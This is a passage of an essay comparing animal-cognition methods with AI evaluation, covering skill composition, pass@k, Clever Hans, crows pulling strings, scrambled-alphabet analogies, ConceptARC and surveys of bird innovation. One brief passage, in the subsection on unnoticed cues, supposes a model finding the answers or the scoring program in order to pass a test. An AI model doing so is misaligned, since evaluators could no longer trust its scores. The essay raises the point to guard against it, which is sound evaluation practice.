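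The design also assumes that subjects lack any skill the experimenters haven't taught them. This is reasonable for pigeons working with boxes, but not for a language model doing ordinary mathematics. One way to avoid this problem is to invent two operations in a small simulated world, then explain both, one or neither to fresh copies of the model. Copies that aren't told about an operation must be able to discover it by experiment, or they have no chance of succeeding.

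### Whether language models join skills they learned apart

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a mathematical version of this experiment, with three types of test problem modelled on Boden's three kinds of creativity. Exploratory problems are harder versions of practised ones. For example, a model that practised counting rectangles in an octagon might have to count them in a twelve-sided figure. Compositional problems require combining two skills that the model practised separately. A model that practised finding the roots of polynomials and the greatest common divisor of whole numbers might have to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Transformative problems resemble the practice problems, but the practised method fails or becomes impractically long, so the model needs a different one.

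The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model, on 1,000 practice problems. Exploratory scores rose by 53 percentage points on harder logic puzzles but only 8 in geometry. On compositional problems, the model often scored above 69% on the separate skills, but its scores on problems that combined them mostly rose by a few points or not at all. Transformative scores stayed near zero in most settings. In one setting involving the rank of a matrix, the score fell by 30 points from about 70%, apparently because practice had reinforced a worse method.

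A follow-up experiment came close to the two-by-two design. In the two compositional settings with the largest gains (7.5 and 15 points), Sun and colleagues replaced one or both practised skills with similar ones. Replacing either skill shrank the gain substantially, and replacing both often eliminated it. We would expect this if the gains came from recombining practised skills, although the gains were small.

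Some of these joint problems were probably not new to the model. Finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials is a textbook exercise, so a success could have come from pretraining. The failure rate should also be compared with the rate expected from errors on the individual steps. If a model gets each of two steps right 70% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will solve only 49% of the joint problems even if it combines the steps perfectly.

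Artificial skills avoid the first difficulty. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model made-up functions that transform strings of characters. When reinforcement learning covered only single functions, the model became good at those but could not chain them. When it covered simple chains, the model could also handle new pairs of functions and longer chains. This ability carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's single skills. Ordinary next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

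He, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same asymmetry in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, using operations such as inserting an item into a list or deleting one. Practice on single operations did little to improve performance on sequences of them, whereas practice on sequences improved both. The hardest tasks required the model to work along separate branches and merge the results. A model trained on single operations performed those almost perfectly, but its accuracy on the whole task soon dropped to almost zero. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a model with 4 billion weights solved 69% of three-part problems if its training had included two-part problems, and 40% if it had not.

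So these models seem to need practice at joining skills, which Epstein's pigeons did not. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the pigeons had to join two skills once, while some of He's tests ran to 30 operations. A model that gets each operation right 95% of the time will complete 30 in a row only about 21% of the time. Park, Kaur and Arora warn in *How does RL induce skill composition?* that researchers often conflate combining skills with handling longer problems. To separate the two, they sorted a model's solutions to a number game by the structure of the calculation as well as its length.

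Practice at combining skills counts as prior exposure, so evaluators should record it. A model that practised other pairs of skills and then combines a new pair has still recombined. If it practised that same pair, its success is much weaker evidence of recombination.

### Whether the base model could already do it

Reinforcement learning complicates the before-and-after comparison. A model may solve more problems because training taught it something, or because it already produced the right answer occasionally and training made it do so more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) began a long dispute by arguing for the second explanation in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared trained models with their base models, the same models before this training.

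They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that is right 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. At a success rate of 0.1%, pass@256 is about 23%. In practice, researchers collect *n* attempts and calculate the share of all possible sets of *k* of them that contain at least one correct answer. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

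On one set of mathematics problems used in training, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 from 9.9% to 42.5% but lowered its pass@256 from 67.2% to 64.3%. With many attempts at the 30 questions from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that training made the models more reliable without giving them fundamentally new ways to reason. Training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning raised its scores at every value of *k* they tested, but that is closer to copying a skilled neighbour than to innovation.

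Lucky guesses are a serious problem at large *k*. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read the base model's working on the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge. They also removed problems whose answers the model could guess without working them out, and saw a similar pattern.

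Even so, the standard for "valid" may have been lenient. One of the two AIME solutions that the paper prints as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the final answer is right. The formula is also right, so the model had in some sense reached the method, but an exam marker would not give full credit.

The choice of problems matters too. Yuan and colleagues object that the pattern holds only where the base model already does well with many attempts, which leaves training little room to add anything. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) give the most careful reply along these lines in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. Like Epstein, they controlled the solver's whole history, in their case by training a small model from scratch on an invented system of rules for shortening strings, such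 as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The model then had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens, and was rewarded only for the final result. On harder problems, writing out the single steps it had learned would have exceeded that limit.

On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, so its average success rate was probably below 1 in 10,000. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts, using shortcuts that combine valid steps, such as going from "bae" straight to "a". These shortcuts appeared reliably only if the early training had included runs of shortening steps. Training on more shortening steps was not enough on its own.

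This is good evidence that training can build procedures that the base model practically never produces. But the problems were difficult because of the limit on length, and the base model might have solved many of them with more space. The shortcuts are also recombinations. The result closest to further invention came when Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment on logic circuits with an existing model, Qwen3-4B. It learned to simplify "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" to "X", which neither the demonstrations nor the training problems had required, and applied this correctly in 7 of 9 circuits. However, the rule closely resembles ones the model had needed in training.

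Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, reached a more sceptical conclusion from an experiment with three of the four cells. They showed three versions of a small model how to solve disguised arithmetic problems by working forwards, backwards, or both, then trained each version on longer problems with reinforcement learning. The version that knew both methods learned which to use and reached at least 95%. The forward-only version levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only version at about 50%, with essentially no improvement on the type of problem their method didn't suit. Reinforcement learning never supplied the missing method, although an experiment with a small model and at most 1,000 training steps can't show that it never would. The result closely matches that of the pigeons that could climb but never pushed.

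These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. In small models, reinforcement learning selected among known methods and, when the task required it, combined known steps into procedures that had been extremely rare. There is little evidence that it added steps the models lacked entirely. The boundary of what counts as "beyond the base model" is also not sharp, because a language model gives almost every string some tiny probability and, with enough attempts, would produce almost any proof by chance.

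More importantly, a solution can still be new even if the base model can reach it. If a base model proved an open conjecture once in 256 attempts, the proof would be just as new to the world. The dispute is about which stage of training produced the ability to find the solution.

### Whether recombination counts as novelty

Part of the disagreement is about words, because the following three descriptions could all apply to the same model. Yuan and colleagues call the ability to chain known functions a genuinely new skill. Krishnamurthy and colleagues treat chaining as an improvement to an existing strategy and say that reinforcement learning does not produce entirely new behaviour. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* attributes its gains on unfamiliar tasks to recombining familiar steps.

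If recombination didn't count as invention because the solver adds no new part, a great deal of human invention wouldn't count either. Epstein lists writers from Henri Poincaré to Arthur Koestler who suggested that new ideas come from connecting old ones. The same standard would exclude every proof, because proofs consist of familiar logical steps, and every sculpture, because sculptors use familiar movements. It is more useful to list the parts beforehand and check which of them the solver had.

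Many achievements involve both recombined skills and further invention. Sun and colleagues cite Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture as an example of how readily mathematicians combine skills, since it uses both Ricci flow (a way of gradually smoothing a curved space) and topological surgery. The mathematician Richard Hamilton had already proposed that combination but got stuck. Perelman also contributed new tools for controlling the flow, so the proof is a poor example of recombination alone. It is also an extremely high standard for a small language model, as it would be for most mathematicians.

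Recombination should count as innovation when the result is new to the relevant population, but some recombinations are far harder to find than others. A thousand known methods form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. Finding the one set that solves a problem can be a major achievement even if every method in it is old. Epstein's pigeons had two relevant skills, one box and one target, so they had very little to search through. A prompt that names the methods to combine leaves a model with a similarly small search, and the evaluator should report that prompt along with the result.

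## Ruling out simpler explanations of success and failure

A solver that succeeds without prior exposure to the solution may still be less inventive than it seems. Somebody may have unknowingly given the answer away, or the solver may have found it by chance after many tries. It may also rely on narrow rules that happen to work on the test. Failures can mislead too, because a solver may have an ability but be unable to show it. An experimenter can check each explanation by changing a relevant detail of the test and comparing the result with what the explanation predicts.

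### Unnoticed cues

In Germany in the early 1900s, the horse Clever Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, and seemed to do arithmetic, read clocks and identify composers. People suspected that his trainer, Wilhelm von Osten, was signalling to him. But Hans also performed when von Osten was away, and an inquiry in 1904 concluded that his abilities were real, as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recounts. Von Osten's absence ruled out fraud by him, but whoever took his place still knew the answers.

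The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested Hans with questioners who did not know the answer. In one test, von Osten whispered a number in the horse's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and Hans had to add them. Neither man knew the sum. Amusing Planet's *Clever Hans* (2020) quotes Pfungst as reporting that Hans got 3 of 31 right. Pfungst repeated each test immediately with the sum known to the questioners, so that he could compare the two conditions on the same problem. Most of his experiments paired conditions in this way, according to Skeptical Inquirer (2013). Hans also failed when he could not see the questioner's face. He had learned to stop tapping when he saw small, involuntary movements by the questioner, which Pfungst could not suppress in himself even when he tried.

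Researchers still forget to prevent experimenters from unintentionally cueing the animal. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complains of reviewing a study in which one person set out the choices, watched the animal choose and recorded the result. *Mental representation and episodic-like memory of own actions in dogs* used a good modern control when testing whether dogs could repeat their own last action on command. A second person silently gestured to the dog to do something while the owner stood with eyes closed and ears blocked, singing loudly, so the owner could not know which action the dog had to repeat.

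A person who talks a language model through a problem can cue the right answer. For example, the person might ask "are you sure?" after each wrong answer and move on after a right one. On a question with four options, a model that tries a new option each time will then reach the right answer after at most three such prompts, whatever it knows. To prevent this, an evaluator can write every message before the session or have someone who does not know the answer talk to the model.

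Nobody can leak the answer to an open problem, but an expert can steer a model away from unpromising approaches. The evaluator should publish the whole conversation and give fresh copies of the model the problem without any guidance. If they succeed as often as the guided copy did, the guidance probably made little difference.

A model with access to files or the internet may also find the answers or the program that scores them. If it could have done so, a high score is poor evidence of problem solving. Researchers should therefore keep both where the model cannot reach them, and should read the record of what it did.

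### Trial and error

Some parrots and members of the crow family can solve the string-pulling problem within seconds of first seeing it. Food hangs from a perch on a long string, and the bird has to pull up a length, step on it to stop it slipping back, and repeat. Because these birds are so quick, some researchers have credited them with insight, meaning that the birds imagine the results of possible actions and use them to choose what to do.

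Taylor, Medina and colleagues (2010), in *An Investigation into the Cognition Behind Spontaneous String Pulling*, tested a simpler explanation of how birds pull up food hanging on a string. Each pull brings the food visibly closer and each step on the string keeps it there, so the bird may not need a plan if the sight of approaching food rewards it at every stage. If so, a bird that cannot see the food properly should struggle. The researchers hung the string through a 3 cm hole in a sheet of plywood so that a New Caledonian crow could see the meat only from directly above, where it is hard to judge whether something is getting closer.

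Four crows first practised with an ordinary string, and three of them got the meat on the first trial. After their first successful pull and step, they followed 96% of pulls with a step. With the plywood in place, they stepped after only 56% of pulls and made ten times as many errors. They went wrong in 63% of attempts made without first looking down the hole, compared with 9% of attempts made after looking.

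Only one of four crows with no experience of string pulling solved the plywood version, and it improved gradually. Another pulled the string 188 times without stepping on it. Another four inexperienced crows had a mirror that showed them the meat from the side. Two of these succeeded, about as efficiently as the experienced birds. In a later test with crossed strings, one tied to meat and the other to a stone, none of the three groups reliably chose the right string. One group usually pulled the string whose top was directly above the meat, which suggests that they did not understand how string and food were connected.

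These results fit the feedback explanation better than a plan made in advance, but not conclusively. The difference between two successes out of four with a mirror and one out of four without could easily be chance. With only four experienced birds, the researchers' statistical test could not have produced a p-value below 1/16, however large the effect. A bird with a good plan might also need to see what it is doing to carry the plan out. And feedback cannot be the whole explanation, because all these species can learn from rewards, yet only 6% of goldfinches and 35% of siskins solved the ordinary problem within an hour. Taylor and colleagues suggest that birds with larger associative brain areas connect what they do with what they see more quickly.

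A language model that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again is also using feedback. The equivalent of the plywood is to hide the results of those runs from the model, or to allow only one submission. If the success rate then falls sharply, the model's success depended heavily on feedback, although here too a good programmer would do worse.

The amount of search also matters. Pass@k accounts for repeated attempts, but a model can also try and discard many ideas within one attempt. According to Mitchell's lecture, a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on a set of ARC puzzles in late 2024, at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle. An evaluator who reports the model's scores at several budgets gives a much better idea of how it succeeds than one who reports only the highest score.

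A solution found by trial and error can still be an innovation, but a solver that depends on that method will do badly where attempts take a lot of time or resources, or where nobody can check them.

Search and insight may be compatible. In *Insightful artificial intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Marta Halina discusses AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Before each move, AlphaGo used a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search to explore possible continuations of the game, with neural networks picking out promising moves and estimating who was winning. Halina argues that, because the program tries out moves internally before playing one, this search is a form of mental scenario building, which comparative psychologists treat as an important part of creative problem solving. But she thinks AlphaGo lacked another important part, generality across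 domains, since it could apply its skill only to Go.

Her claim about scenario building is persuasive if "scenario building" describes a process and implies nothing about experience. But the comparison with crows is a little generous to AlphaGo, because its programmers supplied the rules of Go, so its simulated moves always had the correct results, whereas a crow has to learn how string behaves. The objection about generality is weaker for current language models, which work in many fields. It is harder to tell whether they apply one general method across those fields or many narrow ones.

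### Many narrow rules in place of one general rule

In a 1967 study by D. N. Farrer, chimpanzees saw a picture, waited briefly and then earned food by choosing the matching picture from several. They soon got more than 90% right. Rane and colleagues report that, according to control tests, the chimpanzees had learned 17 separate rules of the form "when this appears, choose that", rather than the general concept of "same". Those rules would not help them match a new picture.

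Pigeons can learn a matching task by memorising the answers or by learning a general rule. In a 2008 study by Bodily and colleagues, pigeons that trained with 24 pictures memorised the answers, while those that trained with larger sets of up to 768 switched to a general matching rule. The task was otherwise the same. The same score can therefore reflect either kind of learning, and the kind may depend on how varied the solver's training was.

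The usual way to check whether a solver learned only surface cues is a transfer test, a changed version of the solved task on which such a solver should fail. Designing one is difficult because each change can introduce a new cue. Brannon and Terrace tested whether macaques could judge the number of items in a display, but the monkeys could have compared the total area of the items instead. Holding the total area constant made the individual items smaller as their number rose, so the monkeys could have used item size. Brannon and Terrace therefore used seven sets of displays, each of which blocked a different shortcut.

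### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

Letter-string analogies have become a common transfer test for language models. For example, if *abcd* changes to *abce*, then *ijkl* should change to *ijkm*. Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or beat people on most problems of this type. But the ordinary alphabet appears often in training data, so the model may have learned which particular letters follow which instead of a general idea of "next".

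Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, therefore gave people and models problems that used 28 rearranged alphabets, and others made of symbols. If *e* and *m* trade places, for example, replacing the last letter of a string with the next letter in the alphabet turns *abcd* into *abcm* and *ijkl* into *ijke*. On simple problems, people did nearly as well as with the ordinary alphabet, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse. On more complex problems, people and models both did poorly, whether or not the alphabet was changed.

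In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that a scrambled alphabet also tests counting, because the solver has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to find those positions and performed at about the human level. Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the next letter in a new alphabet. But naming one letter is easier than keeping track of several, so that check does not rule out the counting explanation.

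This dispute is now mostly of historical interest. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave the scrambled-alphabet problems to five newer models. The harder version uses letters two places apart.

| Model | Adjacent letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning effort) | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
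| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Four of the five models beat the 51.5% that people scored on the harder version in the earlier research. Counting has also become much less of an obstacle. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six recent models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without written reasoning and 99.3% of the time with it. Two Claude models were perfect in both conditions, so the other four must have improved from an average of about 70.5% to about 99%.

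GPT-5.4's result is strong evidence against the idea that models can handle only the ordinary alphabet. It is weaker evidence that the model uses a fully general rule, because Long and colleagues tested a single scrambled alphabet, taken from a problem set that had been public for over two years. That alphabet was new to GPT-4 but may have been in the training data of later models. Generating a new alphabet for every test would take little effort and remove the doubt.

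### Right answers from unintended rules

Another way to detect narrow rules is to ask the solver what rule it used. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) did this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 fairly easy ARC-style puzzles, each built around a simple concept such as "inside" or "above". Models received the coloured grids as tables of numbers, with each number standing for a colour, and were asked to produce the answer grid and state the rule. The researchers then judged whether the rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong.

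In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead took the numbers that appeared least often, sorted them and returned the second smallest. This gave the right answer only because of how the colours happened to be numbered. Among correct answers, o3 stated the intended rule 72.7% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 72.4%, Claude 80.3% and people 91.1%.

The gap is less certain than it looks. The human figure leaves out the 18.8% of rules that were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those had been unintended, the human share would have been 74.0%, about the same as the models'. People also saw pictures, so they had no number codes to exploit. Finally, a stated rule may not be the one the solver used, although the models' grids matched their stated rules in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

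A small follow-up experiment avoids these problems. Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in the public ARC puzzles with ten symbols, such as "&" for 2. This should not affect a solver that has grasped the pattern. GPT-5.2's average score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The model had apparently adapted to the numerical format, though some of the drop could come from how it splits rows of symbols into tokens.

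These models are no longer the strongest, and the original puzzles have been public since 2023. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) therefore generated 1,600 new puzzles and gave each one ten test grids, so that a model could not pass by luck. They tested open-weight models, which are weaker than the best commercial ones. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93.2% of puzzles but all ten in only 23.2%.

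If the model either knew a puzzle's rule or didn't, and made no mistakes applying it, the share of grids it got right and the share of puzzles where it got all ten right would both be about 63%. If it had the same independent 63.5% chance on every grid, it would get all ten right in about 1% of puzzles. The actual result lies between these two cases. The model may have found rules that covered some grids and not others, or found the right rule and made mistakes in drawing the result. A model that knows the rule and draws each grid correctly 90% of the time will get all ten right only 35% of the time. Asking the model to state the rule as well would help to separate these two explanations.

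Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on the new puzzles. With three examples of each puzzle, it solved all ten test grids in 2% of cases. With 24 examples, it did so in 58.3% of cases, more than any of the large models, which were given only three. Like the pigeons shown more pictures, the small model generalised better after more varied training.

Looking inside a model can give further evidence. In Qwen3.5-27B's middle layers, puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving an object, had more similar internal representations than puzzles that required different ones. This held in about 73% of comparisons, against 50% by chance, and in about 72% when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike. So the model seems to represent operations in a general way, but nobody has shown that it uses those representations to solve the puzzles.

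### A case study in transitive inference

Rane and colleagues applied several of these controls to transitive inference in GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The model always answered correctly that A was bigger than C when told that A was bigger than B and B was bigger than C, and it was just as reliable with four items. With chains of seven items, it averaged 97% correct on animals in their true order of size and 92% on meaningless strings. It averaged 78% when the prompt listed the animals in the reverse of their true order, so its knowledge of real animals was affecting its answers.

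The last experiment copied a task that researchers use with animals. Seven words formed a hidden ranking. The model saw two words at a time, chose one and was told whether it was correct, but it practised only on pairs of neighbours in the ranking. It learned each of these pairs within three to five trials. It scored 40%, roughly chance, on new pairs of familiar words.

GPT-4o thus behaved like Farrer's chimpanzees, as if it had stored six separate answers with no ranking to connect them. It may still have been able to form a ranking. The words had no natural order and the feedback never mentioned one, so it was reasonable to treat each pair as a separate fact. Researchers could test this explanation by telling a fresh copy that a ranking exists. A pass would also have been ambiguous, because some theories explain animals' success on this task by simple associations, without reasoning about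 order. The study is too old to show what current models can do, but its design is easy to reuse.

### When a failure is misleading

Animals often fail for reasons unrelated to the ability under test. They may fear a new object, have no interest in the reward, or be unable to see the relevant parts of the task. Taylor and colleagues left string and plywood in the crows' cages for three days before testing so that fear of new objects would not affect the results. They also used a mirror that should have made the task easier, but it may have caused one young crow, Tiga, to fail. Tiga abandoned the apparatus six times after looking at its reflection.

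The trap-tube task is an example of how an unsuitable action can hide an ability. Food lies in a clear horizontal tube with a trap in its floor, and the animal has to push the food out with a stick without losing it in the trap. In a 1994 study by Elisabetta Visalberghi and Luca Limongelli, one of four capuchin monkeys learned to do this. The researchers then turned the tube over so that the trap pointed upwards and could not catch the food. The monkey still avoided the trap, so she had probably learned which end to push from rather than what the trap did.

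For years no ape or bird clearly did better. Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *How great apes perform on a modified trap-tube task*, suspected that apes struggled because they had to push the food away from themselves, so they built a tube that also let apes rake it towards themselves. Nearly all of the ten apes preferred to rake. Two orangutans and a chimpanzee consistently avoided the trap when it worked and ignored it when it was upside down. The same three failed the original version, where they could only push. Their failure there seems to reflect the difficulty of pushing more than a lack of understanding, though the other seven apes did not pass even when they could rake.

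Pictures seem to be a similar obstacle for language models. When Beger and colleagues presented the ConceptARC puzzles as images, o3 produced the right grid 29.2% of the time but stated the intended rule 40.0% of the time. Gemini's figures were 5.8% and 23.5%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so scoring only the finished grids would have undercounted the rules they had found. The test setup can also hide ability, as it did when the official ARC-AGI-3 software discarded a model's reasoning after every move.

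Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, give the name "auxiliary oversight" to the mistake of assuming that a failure always means the ability is missing. They distinguish three types of obstacle:

- The task may demand something extra. Some small models do worse when asked which of two sentences is grammatical than when researchers simply check which sentence the model finds more probable.
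- The model may have too little room to work. Many models fail a problem when they have to answer at once and solve it when they can write out more reasoning first.
- Another process may interfere. A small network trained on arithmetic can develop a general method and still give wrong answers for a while, because answers that it memorised earlier get in the way.

An evaluator could use this reasoning to excuse any failure, so each proposed obstacle needs its own test. The evaluator should remove the obstacle, leave the rest of the task unchanged and see whether the solver succeeds. Mulcahy and Call did this with the tube, and Webb and colleagues did it with code. Even if the solver then succeeds, the help may have supplied part of the ability being tested. Finding a letter's position could be a side issue or part of solving the analogy, depending on what the evaluator wants to measure, and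 it is best to decide that beforehand.

### Morgan's canon and double standards

Most of these controls reflect a rule that the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894. Under Morgan's canon, researchers should not attribute an action to a "higher psychical faculty" if a lower one could explain it. Rane and colleagues recommend the canon to AI researchers as a guard against seeing human traits in machines, and interpret it as a preference for the simplest explanation.

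An explanation that is lower on Morgan's scale is not always simpler. Memorising 17 discriminations ranks lower than having a concept of sameness, but a single rule is simpler than 17 memorised discriminations. The ordering is even less clear for language models, which can store enormous amounts of text but may count poorly. Millière and Rathkopf side with the philosopher Elliott Sober, who wrote of comparisons between species that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism". On this view, evaluators should test explanations that credit a system with less ability as rigorously as those that credit it with more.

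A 2007 study reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012 a second team proposed a simpler explanation, that the babies just liked to see the climber bounce at the top, and their experiments supported it. Then in 2024, according to Mitchell, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. The second team may therefore have been explaining an effect that did not exist.

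Critics also charge that evaluators hold machines to standards that people would fail. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for the habit of defining an ability by human performance and then exaggerating how good that performance is. Some evidence supports the charge. People solved only 73% of the ConceptARC puzzles. In a 2005 study by Francisco Silva and colleagues, human adults also tended to avoid the harmless upside-down trap, since doing so had no disadvantage. Millière and Rathkopf describe a comparison in which people beat language models at complicated grammar, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received none. Given a few examples in the prompt, the models did at least as well as people.

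Millière and Rathkopf identify a related bias, "mechanistic chauvinism", which is dismissing a successful method because people would not use it. A model that adds correctly by an unfamiliar but general procedure can still add. This criticism fairly applies to anyone who treats every unintended ConceptARC rule as a failure. Unintended solutions can even be the more innovative ones, as when cockatoos took the hinges off a window instead of unbending the wire. Claude's rule about the second-smallest number, however, would stop working if someone recoded the colours. To be fair, an evaluator should judge a method by whether it keeps working when irrelevant details change, and should apply the same standard to people in the same format before concluding that a model falls short.

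The table pairs each rival explanation with controls for animals and for AI models.

| Rival explanation | Control for animals | Control for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| **Of a success** | | |
| Somebody gave the answer away | Use a questioner who does not know the answer or whom the animal cannot see | Write prompts in advance, or use a prompter who does not know the answer |
| The solver found the answer or the scoring method | Keep the solution and any trace of it out of sight and smell | Keep solutions and scoring code out of reach, and read the record of the model's actions |
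| Trial and error | Restrict the animal's view of the results | Limit attempts, hide test results, and report scores at several budgets |
| Many narrow rules | Test with new pictures | Test with fresh alphabets or symbols, and use many test items per rule |
| A cue that happens to accompany the answer | Vary size and area separately from number; turn the trap upside down | Recode arbitrary details, and ask for the rule as well as the answer |
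| Familiar content | Use items with no natural order | Use meaningless items, or reverse the familiar order |
| **Of a failure** | | |
| Fear or lack of interest | Let the animal get used to the apparatus, and check that it wants the reward | Check that the model attempts a trivial task in the same format |
| An unsuitable action or format | Allow another action, such as raking | Present the task as text as well as images, and score the rule separately |
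| Too little room to work | Shorten delays and reduce the number of steps | Allow more reasoning, better memory or a tool for counting |

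## Counting innovations outside the laboratory

Controls like these work only on problems that an experimenter has set. Biologists count other people's sightings to find out what animals invent when nobody is testing them. AI evaluators can count announced discoveries in the same way, but the people who announce them usually have more to gain than the birdwatchers who report sightings.

### Bird notes as data

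Ornithology journals have long printed short notes in which professionals and amateurs describe something odd they saw a bird do. In 1997 Louis Lefebvre, a biologist at McGill University, and his colleagues published a count of the new feeding behaviours they found in the short notes of nine journals, with 196 in North America and 126 in the British Isles.

Researchers who use this method choose the journals and years beforehand and read every note, to avoid collecting only famous cases, many of which would involve crows. A note counts if its author presents the behaviour as new for the species, with words such as "novel", "unusual" or "first reported". This leaves much of the judgement to an observer who usually knows the species well, which is safer than leaving it to a researcher whose theory about which birds are clever might bias the count.

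Somebody still has to judge whether each note describes an innovation, so a second person, ideally one who doesn't know the hypothesis, reads the same notes and the team compares the results. The percentage of notes they agree on is a poor measure here, because most notes contain nothing new and two readers will agree about those whatever their standards. Suppose each reader picks 10 notes out of 100 as innovations, but only five of their choices coincide. They agree on 90 notes, but they would agree on about 82 by picking at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the readers' improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. Here it is (90 − 82) / (100 − 82), or 0.44, which is mediocre.

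Biologists also separate food-type innovations, in which a bird eats something new, from technical innovations, in which it uses a new foraging technique. Audet, Couture and colleagues (2024) explain in *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* that eating new foods may just reflect a broad diet, whereas a new technique probably requires problem solving. Finches that open sugar packets clearly belong in the technical group. The tits at the milk bottles are harder to place, because they probably used an old movement to reach a new food. Readers need a written rule for mixed cases, or they will classify the same case differently.

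The database grew from those 322 cases to more than 2,500 by 2016, and Audet and colleagues used a version with 4,455. There are about 11,000 bird species, so even the larger version averages fewer than one report for every two species. The 15 species that Audet and colleagues tested come from families that together supply 967 of the cases. Some of these families, such as the crows, thrushes and starlings, are known for innovating often, and others, such as the wrens, for innovating rarely. Reader and colleagues warn that dividing the cases by both type and taxonomic group soon leaves too few for a detailed analysis.

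### Correcting for attention

People watch some species far more than others. Audet and colleagues used innovation counts corrected for research effort, which they measured by the number of articles published about each species. Suppose species A has 30 reported innovations and 3,000 papers, while species B has 10 innovations and 200 papers. A has three times as many innovations, but only 10 per 1,000 papers, compared with 50 for B.

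Dividing a species' innovation reports by the number of papers about it works only if every paper is equally likely to reveal something new, which is doubtful. Only the first sighting of a behaviour counts, so observers probably find the common innovations early and have fewer left to find by the 3,000th paper. In that case, division gives well-studied species scores that are too low. Researchers can instead use regression, plotting reports against papers for many species, fitting a curve, and scoring each species by how far above or below the curve it lies.

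The corrected comparison depends heavily on the shape of the curve relating reports to papers. If reports rise with the square root of the number of papers, A's 15-fold advantage in papers should give it about 3.9 times as many reports as B. It has only three times as many, so B is still ahead, but by a factor of 1.3 instead of 5. A would be ahead on a flatter curve, where 15 times the papers produced fewer than three times the reports. Anyone who publishes a corrected count should therefore also publish the curve used to correct it.

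The number of papers on a species is also a rough measure of how much people watch it. A genome study adds to the total even though nobody watched the bird feeding, and many people watch common garden birds without publishing anything.

### What observers notice

Even a good correction for research effort does not remove the preference for striking cases. Observers are probably more likely to notice and report a sparrow that does something clever in a car park than one that switches to a slightly different seed. Surveys have recorded innovation in relatively few primate species. Reader and colleagues point out that this may be because few species innovate, or because the survey method detects only the innovators that people notice most easily.

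Only the first instance of a behaviour counts, so the hundreds of records of tits opening milk bottles become a single innovation. This leaves out birds that later invent the same behaviour independently, which the organisers of the British survey thought had happened many times. The count therefore measures the variety of new behaviour in a species, but it is a poor measure of how often individual birds invent or how hard the inventions were.

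Long-term observation of one population avoids some of these problems. At Lomas Barbudal in Costa Rica, Susan Perry and colleagues followed ten groups of wild capuchin monkeys for ten years and reported the results in 2017. They counted a behaviour as new only if nobody had seen it in the first five years. They found 187 innovations, but the monkeys that produced them kept only about a fifth. By a definition that requires learning, most of the others were improvisations, a distinction researchers can't make from a journal note about a single sighting.

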